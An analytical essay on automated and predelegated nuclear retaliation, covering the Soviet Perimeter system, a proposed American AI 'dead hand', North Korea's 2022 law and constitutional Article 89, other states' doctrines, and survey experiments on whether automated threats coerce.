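| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Officer who worked on Perimeter | The officers in the bunker, who may decline |

Korobushin's account differs from the others, and according to Surikov he had advised against the automatic version. He may have been describing a design that never entered service, or only the part of the system that fires the missiles. Blair also first described the system as almost fully automatic, writing in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Yarynich later clarified that people in the command post made the final decision,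 and by 2007 Blair called the system semi-automatic.

In comments under the 2006 post, Podvig insisted that Perimeter had never had an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that a capability for automatic operation had existed in the 1980s, but that the Soviet Union did not use it. Both statements can be true if the equipment allowed automatic launch and commanders left that mode off. Given the testimony and Belyakov's memo, Perimeter's launch process was most likely semi-automated in 1985.

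It is harder to say how much of a safeguard the officers' veto was. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that they "can" launch, meaning that they didn't have to. But they would be underground with dead telephone lines and sensors detecting nuclear explosions, and they would have been trained to follow a checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in their place, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

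### Why keep it secret?

A threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, yet the Soviet Union hid Perimeter even from some of its own officials. Yuli Kvitsinsky, its lead arms negotiator when the system was being built, told Thompson that nobody had informed him about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, had never heard of it either. The United States told Moscow about Looking Glass, the airborne command post that could order retaliation if those on the ground were destroyed.

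The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret partly out of habit, since it kept almost everything secret. Thompson also mentions a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. That fear was reasonable, because the radio stations and command rockets were obvious targets, but it was a reason to hide the details, not the system's existence. Moscow could have announced that it had the system without revealing where any of it was.

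Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to restrain its own leaders. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists."

The logic is sound. Suppose a leader believes that waiting through a real attack would be as harmful as launching on a false alarm, because his country would lose its chance to retaliate. He should then launch once he thinks the warning is more than 50 percent likely to be real, under the rule for weighing the two errors. If Perimeter removes four-fifths of the harm of waiting, that threshold rises to 83 percent. A leader who was 60 percent sure the attack was real would therefore wait if he had Perimeter, instead of launching.

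The historical evidence is much weaker. Thompson writes that Perimeter did this job well during the tensest days of the Cold War, but it entered service more than a year after Petrov's false alarm and the arrival of the Pershings. None of the witnesses describes a leader who held back because of it. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov also spoke some 24 years later, and Yarynich was proud of the system. Belyakov, writing in 1985, wanted the adversary to know about the automatic version, so at least one senior official was thinking of ordinary deterrence.

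Reassuring Soviet leaders also doesn't explain the secrecy. Perimeter would have reassured them just as well if Washington had known about it, and it might have deterred Washington too. The most plausible account is that the Soviets kept it secret out of habit and fear of sabotage, and could do so because it was useful even if no American had heard of it. Yarynich came to think the secrecy was a mistake and wanted Russia to publicize Perimeter to deter future enemies.

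### What Russia has said since

Russian officials have gradually become more open about Perimeter. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, because new missiles could be based closer to Russia.

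Former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump announced on August 1 that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's remarks. The exchange shows that people still recognize the name as a threat, but it gives little evidence of whether American officials believe that a machine would launch Russia's missiles.

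In September 2026 three news organizations reported on a large expansion of the mountain command post. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. Danwatch called this a reactivation because analysts had thought the site was dormant.

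Podvig rejects that word, and The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) put his objection in its headline. The poster indicates that the site had been operating for some time and never closed. He regards the work as a normal upgrade to one of many reserve command posts and sees no sign that the launch rules have changed. The documents support him on this point, because receipts for steel and cable can't show what would trigger a launch.

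Russian state media responded in different ways. *Russia Modernized the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, repeated the main finding. *Secret Bunker, "Dead Hand" and New Russian Nuclear Weapons* (Ikodinović, 2026), on the Serbian site of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, dismissed the talk of reactivation as untrue. Yesina also quoted Western experts on Russia's motives. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation specialist, thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian lecturer in intelligence mentioned the bunker-busting bombs the United States used in Iran, but that attack came in 2025, after the purchases Danwatch documented.

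Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade after 2005, wrote in a newspaper for rocket-force veterans that the system can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, calls the difference enormous, because in the automatic mode nobody can hesitate or recheck the information once leaders have activated the system.

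Podvig thinks it matters much less. If an officer turns a key whenever a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the lock changes little. He worries more about the earlier stage, when people assess warning data and leaders decide whether to give the preliminary command. He is right that a veto is of little use to an officer with no independent information. But the officer could still wait another hour for a radio link to recover, which the automatic mode would not allow. That mode would be most dangerous if leaders activated it at the start of a crisis, as Belyakov's proposal envisaged, because a misread explosion could then lead to a launch without any further human decision.

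As of late 2026, Perimeter almost certainly still exists and has better facilities than before. A successor to its older mobile command rockets was due by 2025. Khalin's claim is good evidence that the automatic mode is technically available, but there is no public evidence that Russia has ever used it on duty or plans to.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force officers, argued that the United States should consider automation because new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

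They considered three solutions that kept the decision with people, and saw serious drawbacks in each. The United States could put its missiles on trucks and trains so that more would survive, strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or place its own weapons near its adversaries to force them into arms control talks. The other option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the launch.

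The American system Lowther and McGiffin proposed shares Perimeter's nickname but would launch under less restrictive conditions. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a break in communications, and by most accounts a person then decides whether to launch. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, before anything had exploded and while the president might still be alive. This would be automated launch on warning, the arrangement most exposed to false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI fails often and that a nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They said that finding some answer to shrinking decision time mattered more to them than this particular proposal.

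Their proposal drew quick criticism. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described it as giving AI control of the launch button. In the fullest reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) denied that the threat had changed much. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary missile, so it gives the president more time. Its Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces from Offutt Air Force Base in landlocked Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but that had been true for decades.

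O'Brien's best argument is that American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines still need an order to launch. O'Brien suggested cheaper solutions, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do. The letters would also be a threshold rule, but they would leave the judgment to a person and wouldn't depend on interpreting a radar screen in six minutes.

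He didn't object to AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba, but they didn't connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. Software that made the connection sooner could have warned leaders planning an invasion that there might be nuclear warheads on the island.

O'Brien argues that choosing when to launch is a different task because an enemy would feed the system false data before a war and destroy its sensors once the war began. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a program that mastered Go, but a Go player can always see every piece. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens O'Brien's general doubts about its abilities. His point about the data still holds, because even a far more capable system can't examine evidence that the enemy has destroyed.

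## Published laws and doctrines: North Korea, Russia, Britain and India

Governments have usually kept their threshold rules secret, as Eisenhower and the Soviet military did. North Korea published one in a 2022 law, and its constitution now lets its leader, Kim Jong Un, delegate authority to use nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain and India each disclose a different part of their arrangements.

### North Korea's automatic clause

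On September 8, 2022, North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, replaced its 2013 nuclear law with a more detailed one. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* examines Article 3, which covers command, clause by clause. Kim has sole command as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body. A State Nuclear Forces Command Organization, whose members he appoints, assists him from decision to launch. Under the last clause, if an attack by hostile forces puts the nuclear command and control system "in danger," then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately," following an "operation plan decided in advance." Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, notes that this provision was new.

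The word "automatically" suggests a machine, and APLN thinks the arrangement probably resembles Perimeter. But APLN describes Perimeter as launching by itself, which most Soviet witnesses deny. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, on the North Korea website 38 North, instead expects the plan to rely on people in the command organization carrying out a prepared order, with launch sites and targets already fixed. Kim would give commanders the order if he feared that an attack was about to cut him off, and survivors would transmit it without reconsidering it. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggests that a senior party official would instead confirm Kim's death and thereby authorize the release of the weapons.

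Either version is more plausible than automated launch, which would need good sensors to distinguish an attack on the command system from other wartime damage. APLN considers North Korea's early-warning system weak.

The law also sets out when North Korea may use nuclear weapons, and CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarizes the five conditions. Three concern attacks that have happened or are imminent: an attack with weapons of mass destruction, any attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, and a lethal attack on important strategic targets. The other two are an operational need to stop a war from expanding or to seize the initiative, and a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or its people.

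The law therefore has two provisions for an attack on the leadership. Kim may strike first if he thinks one is coming, and the automatic clause applies once an attack has put his command system in danger.

Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, doubts that North Korea could reliably carry out the first of these threats, because it would have to watch American and allied bases in South Korea, Japan and Guam to know that an attack was imminent. Watanabe concludes that North Korea's purpose is to threaten to start a war with nuclear weapons, which is more believable than threatening to start one with its inferior conventional forces.

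North Korean officials have interpreted the conditions broadly. In July 2023 the defense minister warned that the growing visibility of American missile submarines and other strategic weapons in the region "may fall under the conditions" for nuclear use, but North Korea did not strike.

### Article 89 of the constitution

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on March 23, 2026, according to a South Korean newspaper cited in *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). Article 89 now explicitly gives Kim command of the nuclear forces. It adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organization, according to the translation accompanying *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

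The same analysis elsewhere uses "should", which would make delegation an instruction. 38 North's *Quick Take* also interprets the article as giving Kim an option, so "may" is the better-supported reading. The article contains no trigger, so Kim could delegate in any circumstances he chose. The article is not itself a threshold rule, but it gives Kim constitutional authority to make one.

Analysts disagree about whether this is new. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. *Quick Take* judges that the plans have probably existed for years and that the 2022 law already contained them. APLN had warned that reading delegation into that law might be excessive. The law's wording supports APLN, because the clause on automatic launch names nobody who would receive authority. North Korea may still have had secret plans for delegation.

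North Korea's party newspaper printed the 2022 law the day after parliament adopted it, but the government was slower to publish the revised constitution, which contains Article 89. The constitution had been offline since March 2024, and South Korea's unification ministry was the first to release the revised text, in early May 2026. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea put it online only in November. Officials may have meant Article 89 as a warning to foreign governments and assumed that the text would leak. But the delay suggests that the article was at least partly for North Korean officers, who would need to know that an order from the command organization could be lawful.

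Kim can change North Korea's constitution or its nuclear law whenever he likes, so neither constrains him much. Lee (2026), in *What Everyone is Missing About North Korea's Reunification Strategy*, argues that putting nuclear command in the constitution "forecloses reversal," but the constitution's recent history suggests otherwise. In 2023, after an earlier amendment, Kim said that nuclear policy was now permanent basic law, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) counts three more rounds of amendments since then. The latest revision lets Kim veto laws and takes away parliament's power to recall him, though Davenport already considered parliament "largely symbolic" in 2022.

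### How the press merged the two texts

In May 2026 many news reports described a new constitutional duty to launch if Kim was killed. United24 Media, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that the updated constitution required the military to strike automatically. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a constitutional "dead hand" but quoted Article 3 of the nuclear policy law. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* reported on Article 89. Lee, who grew up in North Korea and served in its army, also refers to a constitutional provision mandating automatic retaliation.

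The texts show the mistake. In Pyongyang Examiner's (2026) translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, Article 3 is about citizenship. The sentence that IBTimes UK quoted matches the 2022 law almost word for word. Article 89 of the constitution neither mentions Kim's death nor orders a launch. Reports also often misdated parliament's adoption of the text to May, when South Korea released it.

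The reports were right that North Korea has an automatic-strike clause, but they presented a threat more than three years old as a response to recent events. They also described Kim's option to delegate as a requirement to launch.

### Iran and South Korea's plans to strike the leadership

IBTimes UK linked the supposed new duty to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in 2026. Parliament had adopted the automatic clause in 2022, so the killing can't explain it. The killing may have made Article 89 seem more urgent, since it showed that a foreign attack could kill a head of state, but *Quick Take* and the Institute for the Study of War both explain Article 89 without relying on the killing.

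There is much better evidence that Kim was worried about South Korea. Its Kill Chain plan calls for strikes on North Korean missiles, and possibly on the leadership, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the leadership and main military facilities. Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the 2022 law. Panda thought the law's basic message was that killing North Korea's leaders would not spare South Korea and the United States from nuclear retaliation.

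Each of these plans could trigger the other, because South Korea may strike if it thinks North Korea is about to launch, and North Korea may launch if it thinks South Korea is about to strike. If Kim delegated authority in a crisis and South Korean intelligence found out, South Korea might take the delegation as a sign that a launch was near.

Lee assumes that only Kim holds authority to launch, and recommends that South Korea make clear it will target whoever holds that authority. But if Kim had delegated that authority, the threat would also apply to the members of the command organization, who would have a reason to fire before South Korea could kill them.

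### What "in danger" means and who decides

Perimeter reportedly required both nuclear explosions and a loss of communications. The North Korean clause requires only danger to the command system and an attack, which could be conventional. The table applies the published wording to five hypothetical events.

| Event | Does the automatic clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Kim dies of a heart attack | No, because nobody has attacked |
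| A conventional missile kills Kim, but the command organization keeps working | Unclear, because the system has lost its leader but can still function |
| Missiles destroy a nuclear command post while Kim is safe elsewhere | Probably |
| Hackers cut the command system's communications for an hour | Unclear, because the clause does not define an attack |
| Bombers are approaching the capital but have not attacked | Probably not, but Kim may order a strike under the law's other conditions |

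A launch therefore does not require Kim's death, and his death may not be enough to trigger one. The third case is the most worrying because South Korea and the United States would probably attack command posts and communications early in any major war, even if they did not intend to kill Kim. If an officer followed the clause literally, a conventional war could turn nuclear on its first day.

The published wording doesn't say who decides that the system is in danger. If Kim is alive and in contact with his forces, he can order the strike himself, so the clause adds little. If he isn't, the command organization is the obvious body to decide, but the same attack might kill its members. *Through a Glass* points out that a successor would need a separate command center. That leaves the missile units, which would know the least. If headquarters went silent, they might not know whether Kim was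 dead or a bomb had only hit a telephone exchange.

A vague trigger makes it easier for a leader to back down, as Kim did in 2023 over the American submarines. After Kim's death, someone else would have to interpret the same wording.

### Has Kim delegated anything?

*Through a Glass* compares five ways for Kim to pass on his launch authority. An order prepared in advance would keep the decision with him but couldn't adapt to events. A named line of succession would keep a political leader in charge, but the heir might become a rival or choose to surrender and survive. Kim could order a launch and leave the details to commanders, but this fails if he dies before giving the order. Predelegation would cover that case, but it requires him to trust his generals, and he has replaced senior military leaders far more often than his father and grandfather did. The fifth option would predelegate authority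 over short-range weapons only and keep long-range ones under Kim's control.

In 2022, 38 North found no sign in North Korea's law that launch authority would pass to a successor. Article 89 permits delegation to an organization, so the published rules have moved toward predelegation, but it is much less clear that Kim himself has moved toward it.

The Institute for the Study of War sees a practical reason for Kim to delegate launch authority. North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons among more kinds of launchers, many of them mobile, and units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters during a war. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* puts the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and describes realistic exercises in which forces simulate nuclear strikes on South Korea. It treats these exercises as evidence that the forces can authenticate and carry out orders,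 but they are not evidence that anyone other than Kim may give one.

The two texts also leave unclear what should happen if an attack kills Kim before he has delegated launch authority. Under the 2022 law, a strike "shall" follow, but under the constitution, authority belongs to Kim unless he has handed it over. A surviving officer could use the law to justify launching or the constitution to justify waiting. A secret order may settle the matter, but nobody outside North Korea has seen one.

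An adversary doesn't need to be sure that Kim has delegated. In the earlier example without a crisis, a probability of retaliation above 0.10 was enough to deter an attack. Suppose that after a successful decapitation strike, the probability is 0.40 if Kim has delegated and 0.05 if he hasn't. If the attacker puts the chance of delegation at d, its estimate of retaliation is

0.05 + 0.35 × d

This exceeds 0.10 once d is above about 14 percent. In the crisis version of the example, the required probability was 0.30, so d must exceed 71 percent. A vague permission to delegate might discourage an attack in quiet times, but not when South Korea or the United States believes that a North Korean launch is close.

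An attacker would also consider when Kim is likely to delegate. If he waits for signs of a crisis, a surprise attack in peacetime could kill him before he delegates. If he delegates in peacetime, he avoids that danger but accepts a permanent risk that someone will launch without his approval. Article 89 leaves him free to do either.

### Russia: published conditions, but the president decides

Russia, Britain and India made their rules in very different ways.

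| State | Who made the rule | How it can change | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President Putin, by decree in November 2024 | The president can issue a new decree | What happens if the president is dead, and when Perimeter is active |
| Britain | Each prime minister, in handwritten letters | The prime minister can rewrite them, and a successor replaces them | What the letters tell submarine commanders to do |
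| India | A cabinet committee, in January 2003 | The cabinet can adopt a new statement | Who belongs to the alternate chains of command |

Russia's decree of November 19, 2024 replaced a 2020 doctrine that Watanabe thinks was a model for North Korea's law. The 2020 version allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy." The new version requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons is under way and that they are crossing Russia's border. Both versions allow nuclear use in response to attacks on important sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

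None of these conditions obliges Russia to launch. The president decides whether to launch, and the doctrine treats unpredictability about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence.

In March 2025 Russia reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, and that June Ukrainian drones hit long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. Moscow could argue that neither attack met its published conditions for nuclear use, since the drones posed no critical threat to the state and Russia's surviving forces could still retaliate. But the restraint suggests that the conditions set out when Russia claims a right to use nuclear weapons and do not reliably predict when it would.

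The doctrine reveals even less about decapitation. Under the Russian constitution, the prime minister takes over if the president cannot serve, but the doctrine does not explain how a successor would take control of the nuclear forces during an attack, and it does not mention Perimeter. Leaders reportedly activate Perimeter in advance, so Russia could use it and still maintain that the president had made the decision. An adversary therefore can't infer from the doctrine that the president must be alive when the missiles launch.

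### Britain: known letters with secret contents

A new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter gives the commander instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and anyone chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so not even the next prime minister learns what they contained.

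The reported options in the letters are for the commander to retaliate, not retaliate, use their own judgment, or join an allied navy. The letters are therefore a threshold rule, but the response they set may be to do nothing. No act of Parliament prescribes their contents, and a prime minister can write them without the cabinet's approval.

The commander first has to establish that the government is gone. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Silence is weak evidence of an attack, as the American instructions of 1959 showed. But a submarine commander, unlike a general in a bunker, is hidden and can stay at sea for weeks, so waiting another day to check more channels does little harm.

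Adversaries know that the letters exist and that at least one submarine is always on patrol. They have to guess the rest from what politicians say. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision if an attack had killed an earlier prime minister, Harold Wilson, said he would not have retaliated. If the Soviet Union had known both Wilson's and Healey's intentions, it might have found a decapitation strike more attractive.

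Still, the uncertainty probably does Britain little harm. Suppose an adversary sees a one-in-three chance that the letter orders retaliation and a 90% chance that the submarine survives. The chance of retaliation is then 30%, three times what deterrence required in the example without a crisis. The secrecy also helps a prime minister who would never order retaliation, because an adversary has to consider the possibility that the letter orders it.

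### India: political control and alternate chains of command

India's Cabinet Committee on Security, which the prime minister chairs, issued a statement on the country's nuclear doctrine on January 4, 2003. Only a Political Council, also under the prime minister, can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out orders. India pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and promises "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. It keeps the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack.

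The committee also said it had approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities." Pakistan and China can infer that India has planned for the loss of its leaders, but not whether the next person in the chain is a minister or a general, or whether that person could decide to retaliate or only pass on a decision. A 1999 draft by an official advisory board was slightly more specific, placing the authority with the prime minister or "the designated successor(s)."

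India's emphasis on civilian control makes it less likely that generals have independent authority to launch, but does not rule it out. The Political Council could authorize retaliation in advance and leave an officer to judge whether a nuclear attack had occurred. This would be predelegation, but India could still truthfully say that politicians had authorized the strike.

India's published doctrine is easy to revise because it is a cabinet decision rather than a statute. In 2019 the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had so far kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. An adversary who takes that remark seriously can't rely on the published conditions for nuclear use in a crisis.

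### What a text can prove about secret orders

A published law can show what a government wants others to believe and what its officers may lawfully do, but it can't show that a plan exists or that anyone has rehearsed it. When North Korea adopted its 2022 law, a deputy in its parliament said it would make nuclear policy "transparent, consistent and standard," according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. That claim goes too far, and so does the opposite view in Nautilus Institute's *NUCLEAR STRATEGY OF THE DPRK*, that such documents serve propaganda and analysts should study the country's real strategy instead.

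A published text is weaker evidence the more likely a bluffing government would be to publish the same words. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 30 percent chance that North Korea has a working arrangement for retaliation without Kim. Suppose also that a government with such an arrangement would publish a clause like the one in the 2022 law 80 percent of the time, and a government without one 60 percent of the time. Seeing the clause should raise the adversary's estimate only to 36 percent.

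An exercise in which the command organization ordered a simulated strike while Kim was out of contact would be much stronger evidence. If 40 percent of governments with a working arrangement would hold such an exercise, but only 5 percent of those without one would, the estimated probability that North Korea has a working arrangement would rise from 36 to 82 percent. This assumes the adversary discovered the exercise through its own intelligence, because North Korea could stage one for the cameras almost as easily as it could pass a law.

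Silence or a public denial proves little either, as Johnson's denial of predelegation in 1964 showed.

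## Experiments and simulations: do automated threats work?

There is no clear historical case of a government using an automated launch system to coerce another, so researchers rely on experiments and simulations. Schwartz and Horowitz described a hypothetical case to British voters and members of Parliament (MPs) and asked whether they would give in. Automation made respondents somewhat more willing to back down, though not consistently, and it isn't clear why. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. These games included no automated threats, but they show how often the models gave way to ordinary nuclear threats.

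### The Estonia scenario

Schwartz and Horowitz gave their respondents a scenario set in 2030. In it, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. He says he will do so at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

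The threat came in two versions. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announced that artificial intelligence would launch a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and the agencies confirmed that the system was on.

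The system in the survey follows a threshold rule that is very easily triggered. It would start a nuclear war over a conventional missile, on sensor reports alone, while the leader was alive and able to decide. Perimeter reportedly requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The system in the survey also has a different purpose, because Russia is using it to protect a conquest.

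Respondents estimated how likely Russia would be to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it would be to use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose crossing the line.

### What voters said

The first sample, in September 2023, was 800 British citizens. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more opposed to crossing the line, with 20 percent strongly against it compared with 10.9 percent of the human-controlled group. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing it.

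Some of this difference may have come from the wording. Reading that Putin would make the final decision reminds people that he might decide not to launch, while those who read that a computer would make it may assume that nobody can override the system. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore removed both sentences and ran the survey again in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant, although it pointed in the same direction. Their later article reports a rise in credibility of over 13 points for a public sample of more than 1,000, which fits this second survey.

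The two threats still differed in one way. The automated system would respond to the deployment of strike aircraft, while the human-controlled threat mentioned only their use against Russian forces. Some respondents may have thought an automated launch more likely because its trigger was easier to meet, regardless of whether a human or a machine controlled it.

In an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), respondents first read a threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. In it, Putin warned NATO against attacking and said that Russia could detect an attack. In the first survey, 35 percent then thought that crossing the line would probably lead to nuclear use. After they read an explicit nuclear threat, either automated or human-controlled, that figure rose to 56 percent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Support differed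 by no more than about five points between the automated and human-controlled threats. Putin therefore gained more from making the nuclear threat explicit, which required building nothing, than from automating it.

The explicit threats also caused a backlash against Russia. Respondents saw it as more dangerous, and were more willing to raise defense spending a lot and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to add to this backlash, but they found no significant increase. They suggest that any nuclear threat alarmed respondents so much that automation could add little.

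Public opinion can influence the people who decide whether to defend Estonia. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) reports an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British officials. High public support for a nuclear strike made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. A frightened public might similarly make it easier for a government to back down.

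### What members of Parliament said

In October 2024, 117 MPs took the survey, with the same wording used for the second public sample. Each read the vague warning and then both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows their average answers, as reported in *Out of the Loop*.

| | Vague warning | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
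| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake if NATO holds back | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Support among MPs for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net shift of about ten people. But the MPs thought nuclear use almost equally likely under both threats. They also saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident, whereas voters in the first survey put that risk over 13 points higher when a computer was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may be more confident than voters that a government would test such a system thoroughly before switching it on.

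These results don't fit the study's theory that automation makes a threat more believable, which leads people to back down. The MPs backed down without finding the threat more believable. Even among voters, *Out of the Loop* attributes only part of the effect, somewhat over a quarter, to the threat's greater credibility.

The answers about accidents make the result harder to explain. The important figure for someone deciding whether to cross the line is how much crossing it adds to the danger. Crossing the line raised the MPs' estimate from 26.3 to 38.5 percent, or about 12 points, with Putin in control, and by about 11 points with the computer in control. By their own estimates, then, holding back reduced the danger slightly less when the computer was in control than when Putin was. Similarly, automation raised the estimates of voters in the first survey by about as much if NATO held back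 as if it attacked. The two questions may not be fully comparable, since a respondent might imagine an accident as one stray missile and a deliberate launch as the start of a larger war. Still, the small gap between the danger of holding back and the danger of attacking may help explain why the average MP leaned toward defending Estonia despite a 39 percent chance of nuclear use.

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations for the MPs' answers is that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome, even if they didn't think it more likely. But an MP who is sure that the chance is 39 percent should expect the same average loss as one who thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 68 percent, so the explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds more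 than known ones, as many people do.

The other explanation is that an MP who wanted to back down might find it easier to justify this to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. If so, automation could help the threatening country even if it doesn't make the threat more credible, because it gives the other side an excuse to give in.

The survey measured how likely MPs thought it was that at least one nuclear weapon would be used, but not how many they expected. It therefore could not test whether they expected a computer to keep launching for as long as NATO kept attacking. If they did, the 39 percent chance of nuclear use would be a chance of a much worse war.

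The design could also have affected the answers. People who see both versions can guess what is being compared and try to give the answer the researchers expect. They may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real difference. *Out of the Loop* cites research that found little evidence of either problem. It also cites standard errors 20 to 58 percent lower than in comparable studies that show each person one version, a gain in precision that matters with only 117 MPs. If the MPs had been trying to please the researchers, they would probably also have said that the automated threat was more credible, but they didn't. The result still depends on about ten people, and the same effect was not significant in the larger second sample of voters.

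### Believing a rule and believing a claim

The scenario included confirmation that the system was on, so the experiments measure how people respond to a threshold rule they have good reason to believe is real. They do not test how a government could persuade anyone of that.

In the human-controlled scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed the threat, so the comparison is fair in that respect. In a real crisis, though, confirming that Putin had given an order would be much easier than confirming that a computer would launch without him.

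The 12.3-point rise is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, people who saw a one-in-four chance that the system was real would raise their estimate by only about 3 points. The effect could shrink more slowly if even a slight chance of facing a machine frightened people, or become negative if they took the claim as evidence that Putin was bluffing about everything. Schwartz and Horowitz leave this question to future research.

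Schwartz and Horowitz also tested only one crisis. Britain's own nuclear weapons, its duty to defend Estonia and the earlier Russian threats that came to nothing should make the threat less effective, while Russia's history with Perimeter and the losses it has accepted in Ukraine should make it more effective. They consider the crisis a fair test on balance, but the size of the effect could differ for another country or dispute.

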